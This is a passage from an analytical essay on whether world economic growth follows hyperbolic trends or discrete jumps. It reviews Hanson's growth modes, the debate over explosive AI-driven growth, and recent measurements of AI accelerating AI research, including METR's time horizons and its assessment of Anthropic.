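| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. In this formula, total growth is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes. The weight of the new mode rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. Measured in doubling times of the new mode, the transition takes under three for farming but almost 70 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

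In this fit, the transition to industry was only half complete in 2020, which is why the table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years even though output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His parameters imply that growth averaged about 5.3 percent a year between 2000 and 2019 and has risen further since. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged 3.7 percent, so his preferred version has so far predicted too much acceleration.

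The figure for foraging is the least reliable. Roodman found that the estimate of half a million people probably contains an arithmetical mistake. The area and population density in the original 1984 paper multiply to almost 10 million, and its author readily assumed there was an error. The estimate of 10,000 people covers only the breeding population from which modern humans descend, which may have been a small part of everyone alive. If there were 10 million foragers in 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, the population would have shrunk, so it would have no doubling time. The result also changed between drafts. A mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes a version in which foraging doubled every 130,000 years. That would make farming about 140 times as fast as foraging instead of 250.

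### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson's forecast takes the following steps:

1. Each mode grew between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before.
2. If there is another mode, assume that its speed relative to industry will resemble one of these past ratios.
3. Dividing industry's 6.3 years by the three ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.
4. To estimate when it will begin, assume that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings.

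The estimated date of the next growth mode depends heavily on how one counts doublings. World output doubled about nine times under foraging and between seven and eight times under farming. By that standard, a new mode should have replaced industry in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the date is 2072. Counting only the growth of each mode's own term gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

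The forecast also changed as Hanson revised the work. The table starts with a 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and the 2000 revision of the paper. The later rows come from *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a Hanson essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, and from Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Year of forecast | When the new mode arrives | New doubling time |
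|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| 2000 | Within the next century | Perhaps as short as two weeks |
| 2004 | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008 | Already overdue, or around 2075 | A week to a month |

According to the 2008 article, output doubles every 15 years and growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold. Those figures give a doubling time of three weeks to three months, so the article's shorter range of doubling times seems to be based on the assumption that industry will first reach its full speed.

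Two transitions justify very little of this precision. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples, those for farming and industry give a 95 percent range for the next doubling time of about 50 minutes to 12 years. Including the ratio between foraging and animal brains narrows the range to between three days and two months. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from treating the brain size of the largest animals as comparable to world output. All these ranges also assume there will be another growth mode, which can't be inferred from the ratios.

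The method would have had mixed success in the past. A forecaster in 1700 who knew only about the transition from foraging to farming would have expected the economy to double about every four years in the next mode, which is the right order of magnitude. But if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging, the Industrial Revolution would have come around the year 3200.

Hanson ran an easier test by fitting his models to data up to 1900, when industrial growth was already under way. The four-term sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold over the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise. In his data, output actually rose 37-fold. He concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

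### Comparing the fits

Hanson's two models had average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. But each of his models has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three, so their closer fit is unsurprising. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano added that the extra parameters make any particular version of the jump account less likely before one looks at the data.

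The hyperbola also needs no special explanation for the Industrial Revolution. If growth rises with the size of the economy, we would expect the larger economy after 1800 to grow faster. The jump account needs a cause for each transition, and adding exponentials together does not supply one. Roodman points out that Hanson's equation, taken literally, implies that the processes behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors. But with a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial economy would have been about 10 billion times smaller in 1400 than in 1900. That is less than one person's output, so something must have started the industrial economy after 1400.

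Roodman's results give the jump account some support, because his model's errors followed a pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the model's predicted range, and from 1960 onwards it was progressively lower. Random shocks around a smooth trend should not alone produce this pattern. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he knows of no simple set of equations that would produce them.

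Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but he thought the truth was probably messier. Growth in each earlier era may have been irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. In that case the Industrial Revolution could still be a real break, but the earlier eras would have no stable growth rates for calculating Hanson's ratios.

Breaks can also separate periods of non-exponential growth. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) usually rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. He also found that this annual amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, percentage growth would slowly decline. Philippon's breaks are much closer together than Hanson's, so even researchers who agree that growth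 has jumped can disagree about when and how often.

### Nielsen's argument against dividing the curve

Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, rejects the division of growth into separate periods. On an ordinary graph, a hyperbola looks almost flat for centuries and then almost vertical. Nielsen (2017) argues in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* that the apparent turning point is an illusion. On a graph of the reciprocal, 1/N, the hyperbola is a straight line, and no point on it marks the start of an explosion. He concludes that the same mechanism must explain both the slow and the fast growth, and that the Industrial Revolution needs no explanation of its own.

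He is right about the curve, but his conclusion depends on whether history followed it. His hyperbola for population gives 115 million people in the year 1, below even Deevey's low estimate of 133 million. A single hyperbola also conflicts with Yakovenko's finding that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700.

Even a perfect fit would not prove a single mechanism. Kurzweil's curve for computing is fairly smooth, although it spans five different technologies. Nielsen's curves for population and output also have different singular dates, about 2045 and 1979, so one hyperbola cannot describe both. He argues that both began to diverge from their curves around 1950.

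Nielsen claims that growth was always hyperbolic, and he supports this mainly by citing his own papers. Most leading economic historians instead treat the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked.

### What caused the Industrial Revolution

Economic historians disagree about the cause of that change. In Joel Mokyr's account, progress slowed once people had adopted earlier important inventions, such as water mills and the printing press. In the eighteenth century, practical skill and scientific understanding began to reinforce each other, so that inventions led to more inventions. Robert Allen instead emphasizes Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to develop machines that replaced workers. The machines raised productivity and wages, which gave firms a reason to develop more machines.

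Others point to energy. Until people used coal on a large scale, the supply of land limited how much energy they had, because most of it came from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood.

All of these causes built up over a long time, but according to Mokyr and Allen, they also created a feedback that had been absent or too weak to last. Gradual causes can therefore produce a real break. Hanson found a possible sign of this in the history of science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. If science was the source of industrial growth, the new mode was already growing at nearly its full rate while the economy as a whole still grew slowly.

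Unified growth theory, developed by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, tries to explain the whole sequence with one model:

1. At first, population and technology raise each other, as in Kremer's model, while income per person stays low.
2. When technology changes quickly enough, education becomes more valuable, and parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better.
3. Educated workers speed up technology further. Population growth slows, and income per person rises steadily.

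Nielsen criticizes this theory for dividing history into three regimes of growth, but the regimes are outcomes of the model, and the same rules apply in all of them. In the model, gradual causes produce a distinct transition once technology is changing fast enough to affect how parents raise their children.

In other models that Roodman surveys, people move from farming to manufacturing as manufacturing becomes more productive. One model, by Gary Becker and two colleagues, has a stable poor state and a stable rich one. Luck can affect which state a society ends up in, so the Industrial Revolution need not have happened when it did.

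The location of the Industrial Revolution is a problem for explanations based only on population. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, yet the decisive inventions came mostly from Britain. Supporters can reply that these explanations describe the world as a whole, and that chance or local conditions decide where a breakthrough happens first. But if local conditions matter that much, they could also have affected when the Industrial Revolution began.

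Christiano suggested that a break in world growth could come from a small group that outpaces everyone else. Suppose a region with 2 percent of world output grows by 3 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 0.3 percent. The region reaches half of world output after about 145 years, and world growth rises from about 0.35 to 1.65 percent a year, even though neither part's growth rate has changed. A sharp local break can therefore look like smooth acceleration in figures for the whole world.

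### Breaks without a singularity

Growth within each mode is exponential, so output stays finite at every date through any finite series of modes. The jump account therefore allows a discrete break without a mathematical singularity. Roodman noted that an endless series of modes could make output infinite by a finite date. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks for eight doublings, it would last 16 weeks. If each later mode were 150 times as fast as the one before and also lasted for eight doublings, all the later modes together would take about 18 hours. Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits instead, probably within a few decades of the next transition.

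AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in jumps, growth within the current mode should be slower than a continuously accelerating curve implies, but a much faster mode could follow. A long period of steady growth is then only weak evidence against a jump, since farming economies grew slowly for thousands of years before industry. Hanson's 2004 essay illustrates how short the warning might be with an example in which world growth is 6 percent a year in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

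The forecast comes from past growth rates, so it doesn't depend on machine intelligence or any other particular cause of the next transition. Hanson proposed machine intelligence as the cause because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Energy, transport and farming each account for a small share, so even a very large improvement in one of them would have a limited effect on the total. Machines that could do most human work would remove the economy's main shortage, labor, because factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and train children.

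Hanson's scenario does not depend on an intelligence explosion either. He thought machines that matched people at most important mental tasks would be enough for very rapid growth. They would speed up innovation too, but the jump in the growth rate would come largely from the number of machine workers and the falling cost of making them. So if the world economy suddenly grew much faster, that would not show that machines had begun to design ever more intelligent successors.

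When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he pointed out a tension with Hanson's other work. Hanson had argued that the world economy is slow to absorb even very broadly useful technologies, such as computers, and that a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into much faster growth. The argument about wages is a partial answer, since computers had mostly helped workers instead of replacing them. It shows that machines that replace workers could have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the economy would adopt them within a few years.

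Hanson proposed ways to test the model in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. If the model is right, at some point in the next century or so the economy should shift to doubling every month or faster, and the shift should take no more than about five years. One reader objected that most people who heard the forecast would be dead before anyone could check it.

Archaeological evidence can already provide a test. Hanson predicted that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without a sudden leap in human creativity around 50,000 years ago. He cited evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that some features of early farming villages appeared at a settlement in Jordan 20,000 years ago. These finds count against a sudden leap, but they are equally consistent with continuous acceleration and a slow change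 between growth modes. They also fit poorly with Hanson's curve from 2000, in which the move to farming was the sharper of the two transitions.

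## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

The hyperbolas and Hanson's preferred curve all predicted faster growth after 2000 than has occurred. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is 0.83 percent in 2026. World output growth fell from roughly 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent recently. Slower population growth directly accounts for more than half of that fall, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest.

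In the richest economies, which cannot grow by copying others, growth leveled off much earlier. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1870, and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers did not permanently raise that rate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) reports that growth in total factor productivity in the United States rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was down to about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. Much of the world's acceleration up to 1960 therefore came from population growth and from poorer countries catching up, and less of it from faster discovery at the technological frontier.

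### How richer societies broke the population loop

In Kremer's model, extra output supports extra people, who have extra ideas. The first step failed. In the demographic transition, which has now reached almost every country, better food, sanitation and medicine lower the death rate, and population grows quickly. Some decades later people start having fewer children, and growth slows. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have about 2.2 now, which is close to the number that keeps a population constant. In South Korea, which became rich within two generations, the figure was about 0.75 in 2024.

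Demographers disagree about how much of this to attribute to the cost of education, women's wages, contraception or the survival of more children. Whatever the causes, higher income used to mean more surviving children and now goes with fewer, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

Population growth would soon have fallen below the hyperbolic trend in any case. Von Foerster's formula requires growth of 4 percent a year by 2002, about the fastest that any large country has sustained, and 10 percent by 2017. Women can't have children fast enough for 10 percent growth, and a child needs around twenty years to grow into a parent or a researcher. In Ord's terms, the population feedback loop has a long generation time, which can't be shortened below a certain minimum.

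The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the same limit may explain the Industrial Revolution. In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), which he based on a conversation with Christiano, he suggests that technology began to improve faster than population could grow, first in England around 1650, and that the surplus raised income per person. On this account, total output stayed on its old curve, and only the use people made of growth changed. Alexander admits that the idea depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. It is also hard to reconcile with Yakovenko's finding that the population curve itself changed around 1700.

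### Why more researchers did not speed up growth

Fewer births need not mean fewer researchers, because a rich country can put a larger share of its people into research, as the United States did. In the 1995 paper that introduced the equation used above for AI research, Charles Jones noted that the country had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987. Growth models of the time implied that five times as many researchers should produce five times as much growth, but growth had not risen.

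Jones's explanation, called semi-endogenous growth theory, is built into that equation. Ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers has to keep rising for growth to stay steady. In the long run, therefore, the growth rate of income per person depends on how fast the research workforce grows rather than on its size.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly research gets harder. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

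| | Computer chips, early 1970s to 2014 | Whole US economy, 1930s to 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers achieved | Density doubled about every two years throughout | Productivity growth fell by nearly half |
| Effective number of researchers | Rose 18-fold | Rose 23-fold |
| Research productivity | Fell 18-fold | Fell 41-fold |
| Average fall per year | 6.8 percent | about 5 percent |

The annual figure for chips comes from the 2017 draft, as reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At the rate for the whole economy, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

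The two cases have very different implications for future acceleration, though people often cite both as evidence against it. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Each doubling of input therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, so r, the ratio used above for software, is about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1. Chip research would have accelerated if chips had been able to do it. (Density is a generous measure, since doubling a chip's transistors would not make it twice as good at engineering.) For the whole economy, r is only about a third. At that value, each doubling of productivity requires cumulative research to grow eightfold, so with a fixed number of researchers each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

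The 23-fold rise in researchers also had sources that must run out. As a country gets richer, employers pay researchers more, so spending the same share of output on research hires only the same share of the population. The number of researchers can outgrow the population only if their share of it keeps rising, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. In a 2022 review, Jones estimated that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points by which US income per person has grown each year since the 1950s. He attributed most of the rest to changes that can happen only once, such as longer schooling, better use of talent and a larger share of workers in research. On this estimate, temporary causes have sustained the apparently stable growth of recent decades. In another 2022 paper, Jones showed that if population shrinks steadily, the stock of knowledge levels off and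 living standards stagnate.

### A finished acceleration or an interrupted loop

One reading of this history is that the acceleration was a phase that is now over. On this view, growth accelerated because people had larger families as output rose, and it stopped accelerating when they no longer did. The growth rate will now hold steady, or fall as ideas get harder to find and populations shrink. This reading doesn't depend on any unproven technology, and it fits the last sixty years.

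On the other reading, one step in the loop has failed, and the loop would start again if that step were restored. Alexander, whose post is the best-known statement of this view, argues that industrial societies replaced missing people with machines, which raised output but not the number of inventors, because "tractors can't invent things". The economy had lost "a surefire way to convert money into researchers". AI could supply one, since a company that earns more could run more AI researchers, whose work would raise its earnings again. They would not have to be much smarter than people. Alexander calls the argument very speculative and expects some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually.

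His historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. He claims that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome who plotted the world economy's doubling times would have predicted infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. But the ancient output figures are modern guesses, and Yakovenko's fit to population before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. This criticism doesn't affect his argument about converting money into researchers, which relies on how research works now.

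A simple version of Jones's model shows what it would take to restore the link. If research effort rises in line with output, growth accelerates when r for the whole economy plus the share of production that comes from inputs that expand with output is greater than 1.

- In a farming economy, higher output supports more people and more tools, and only land is fixed. These inputs account for about two-thirds of production. With r at a third, the sum is about 1.
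- In a modern economy, only capital expands with output, and it accounts for about 40 percent of production. The sum is about 0.7, even on the generous assumption that research effort keeps up.
- If machines did 90 percent of the work by value, and companies could build more of them as output rose, the sum would be above 1.2.

The r of a third comes from modern data, so the figure for farming is only a rough guide. But the same rule implies borderline acceleration in the past, none today, and clear acceleration after near-complete automation. AI researchers alone might not be enough to accelerate growth, because at today's capital share that would require an r above 0.6. With r at a third, machines would also have to take over much of ordinary production.

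We can't use the slowdown since 1960 to choose between the two interpretations, because both were designed to explain it. They differ only on what would happen if machines could replace workers and researchers.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats production as a long list of tasks, all of them needed to some degree. When machines make one task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the tasks that machines cannot do come to make up most of the economy. Farming, the usual example, employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now. It has become so productive that further improvements add little to total growth. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

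Suppose, for simplicity, that people need every task in fixed proportions and that automating a task makes it free. If machines take over half of the tasks, all the workers move to the other half and output doubles. If machines take over 99 percent, output rises a hundredfold. But if they take over 3 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by about 3 percent a year indefinitely, without accelerating. Two centuries of continuous automation are therefore compatible with steady growth, and AI could in principle continue that pattern.

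Growth would speed up if machines took over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and in the model it can explode if they take over every task. Aghion and his co-authors distinguished two kinds of explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the number of people is fixed, a single essential task that only people can do prevents both.

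It is hard to know in advance whether such a task exists. In a 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo argued that machines need to do only the work that growth depends on. People could keep performing live theater forever without holding back the production of steel or computer chips. This weakens the bottleneck argument for many services that people would prefer to buy from other people, but not for tasks that growth depends on, such as running a slow experiment or getting permission to build a power station.

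### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If a break of this kind were coming, there should be signs of it in ordinary economic statistics. Nordhaus derived several such signs from a model of an economy with two inputs, labor and "information capital" such as computers and software. In the model, labor grows slowly, if at all, and information capital improves quickly.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when prices change. If it is below 1, information capital gets cheaper faster than firms buy more of it, so its share of spending shrinks and labor limits growth. If it is above 1, firms buy so much more that its share rises towards 100 percent. The economy then consists of information capital producing more information capital, and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and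 information capital improving by 10 percent a year, nothing dramatic happened for decades, then growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, even as labor's share of income fell towards zero.

Nordhaus counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. His model never produces an infinite value, because machines improve at a fixed 10 percent a year no matter how rich the economy gets. In the limit, the growth rate rises exponentially, which makes output a double exponential like the one Kurzweil fitted to computing.

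An earlier version of the paper, with data up to about 2015, gave these results for the United States:

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to tell apart from it | Ambiguous | none |
| Productivity growth rises | It has fallen since the 1950s | Negative | none |
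| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | none |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | A slow rise, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive | more than a century away |
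| Hidden gains from information technology appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad rise | Negative | none |

Two of the six tests were positive and three were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". The date of 2100 comes from extending the rise in capital's share in a straight line until it reaches 80 percent, the level at which growth passed 20 percent a year in his simulation.

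That extrapolation is the weakest part of the exercise. It assumes that the share will keep rising at its recent pace, but under the loop reading the pace will change once machines can do most work. The negative results are better evidence, but they show only that a takeoff had not begun by 2015, and we can infer little from them about 2040. Nordhaus saw no reason for the elasticity of substitution to stay constant, and he estimated it from machines that could not do most mental work.

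Participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised similar doubts. One thought the tests relied on fairly little data, all of it recent, and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like, but still thought the recent stagnation should be given some weight. In the historical record, acceleration tends to persist for a few doublings, and so does its absence. Roodman's model does not account for this persistence, and including it would delay his date of 2047 by at least 20 to 40 years.

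### The tests on later data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats part of Nordhaus's exercise every month. It keeps three of his six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The researchers dropped the elasticity of substitution and the hidden gains because they could not measure either regularly. They dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. The ratio might rise if capital accumulates before automation raises output, but it would eventually fall as each machine produced more. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore less informative.

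The lab added other series, for a total of 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 they stood as follows:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research assets; growth in electricity generation |
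| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labor productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of how far machines produce goods without labor along the whole supply chain |

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. This indicator was neutral in an earlier edition.

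No indicator counted against a transformation, partly because of how the researchers scored them. They fitted a trend to each series up to 2019, then compared recent values with the trend's 2010 level instead of extending the trend to the present. A share that has risen steadily for decades therefore scores as strong evidence if it simply keeps rising. Both strong indicators are of this kind, so they fit the trend reading as well as the loop reading. The loop reading can be right about the economy only if the indicators that measure growth itself change, and these showed no break. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

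### The dispute over explosive growth

Economists and forecasters usually call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, ten times the current rate. At 30 percent, output would double about every two years and eight months. Tom Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), makes the fullest case that this could happen. Davidson found no strong reason in economics to expect growth to stay at about 3 percent a year until 2100, a path that would rule out a transformation by AI this century. Growth has been steady for only a short time compared with the long period of acceleration before it, and standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines can replace human labor.

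Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the dispute in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They identified three ways in which AI could raise growth about tenfold:

1. An AI workforce would expand with output, as the human population once did. Doubling every input would double output, and the extra ideas would add more on top.
2. The workforce could also expand very quickly. If a machine worker earned its own cost in a year, the number of machine workers could double every year, without any new ideas.
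3. Automating a large part of the economy within a few years would give a big one-time boost, spread over few enough years to count as explosive growth.

The second route is easy to overlook because the debate usually focuses on research. It makes falling research productivity less of an obstacle, but depends heavily on the cost of robots and computers and the supply of energy and materials.

Erdil and Besiroglu then examined nine objections. They thought most were unlikely to decide the matter, and explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labor broadly, but they considered high confidence unjustified. The objections they could not dismiss included regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and slow automation. Regulation is particularly hard to assess because it would have to hold in every large economy, since a country that allowed fast growth would soon outweigh the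 others.

Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6 percent of output and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent, for a total productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. The arithmetic is sound for a technology that makes a fixed set of tasks cheaper. But Acemoglu took his list of tasks from studies of the AI of 2023, and he left out the possibility under dispute, that AI will speed up research.

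Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti included that mechanism in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and still found only a slow change. They used US data to estimate how much past growth came from handing tasks to machines that improve faster than people do, then projected the process forwards with automation of both production and research. Growth accelerated over the following 75 years, but output was only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher in 2060. The change was slow because of what they call weak links, the tasks that people still do and that hold back everything else. Because they calibrated the model on past automation, the projection holds only if AI takes over tasks at roughly the historical pace.

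*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. In its model, the economy needs many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, but machines can fully replace workers within each task and get better at it as firms collect data. Extra data bring diminishing gains but, unlike machines, do not wear out. Data and investment in capital are together enough to make output infinite at a finite date. The model does not need the assumptions Nordhaus needed, that machines improve at a fixed exponential rate and that capital and labor are easy to substitute overall. It does need machines to be able to learn the hard tasks from data, which people who stress weak links doubt.

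So these economists mainly disagree about the last tasks, and economy-wide figures cannot yet settle the disagreement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as "early and mixed", although gains in narrow tasks are measurable. According to Quartz, the report also cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI has contributed 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity. Acemoglu would predict a contribution that small in the early years. But even Jones and Tonetti's acceleration would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth before 2040, which is well within normal year-to-year variation.

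## What measurements of AI progress show

If AI is speeding up AI research, the abilities of AI systems should change well before national productivity does. Two public series, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have tracked those abilities for several years. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic that covers models the company had not released.

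### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of the tasks. Human time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

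OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon rose to 214 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025 and to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In METR's January 2026 update, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
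| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimate since 2024 depends on few models, and several later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. Even the slowest of these recent rates is more than twice the rate for the whole period since 2019, so horizons no longer follow their earlier curve.

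METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tests had too few tasks that long. To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range tested. Suppose the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and the longest tasks are nine that take people eight hours each. A model that completes six of the nine has a horizon of 16 hours, and completing two more would raise it to 64 hours. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

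The original series therefore stopped being informative just as AI began to do a noticeable share of AI research. In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

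### The capabilities index

Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. It later estimated that the score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The two annual rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a second acceleration.

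A straight line on the index represents exponential growth. The public record looks like two straight lines that meet in 2024, the second steeper than the first. If AI had sped up research more with each new model, we would expect the line to keep bending upward over the next two years, but it has stayed roughly straight.

### Other causes of a steeper slope

The acceleration of 2024 probably came too early for a feedback loop to explain it. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have contributed much, and nobody proposed them as the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of comments, links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

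A new training method can keep progress fast for several years. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could increase that compute much faster than their total compute. This faster growth has to end once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that progress would slow down again in 2026 or 2027. Anyone who fitted a curve to the fast years could have mistaken the effect of the new method for feedback.

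The overall trend can also speed up when a faster-growing company takes the lead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate approaches tenfold even if neither company speeds up. The best score on a capability index can accelerate in the same way.

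To identify a loop, researchers need data on inputs, and most of those data are inside the companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and records of training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees, and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

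The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks.

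The unreleased models affect the estimate. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

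After seeing Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, METR was confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more training compute than before, but its compute was already growing before October 2025 and had contributed to the earlier slope. Compute would have had to grow faster to make the slope steeper. This finding alone does not rule out the effect of compute for experiments, which also helps researchers find better algorithms.

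METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If that is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it had lasted.

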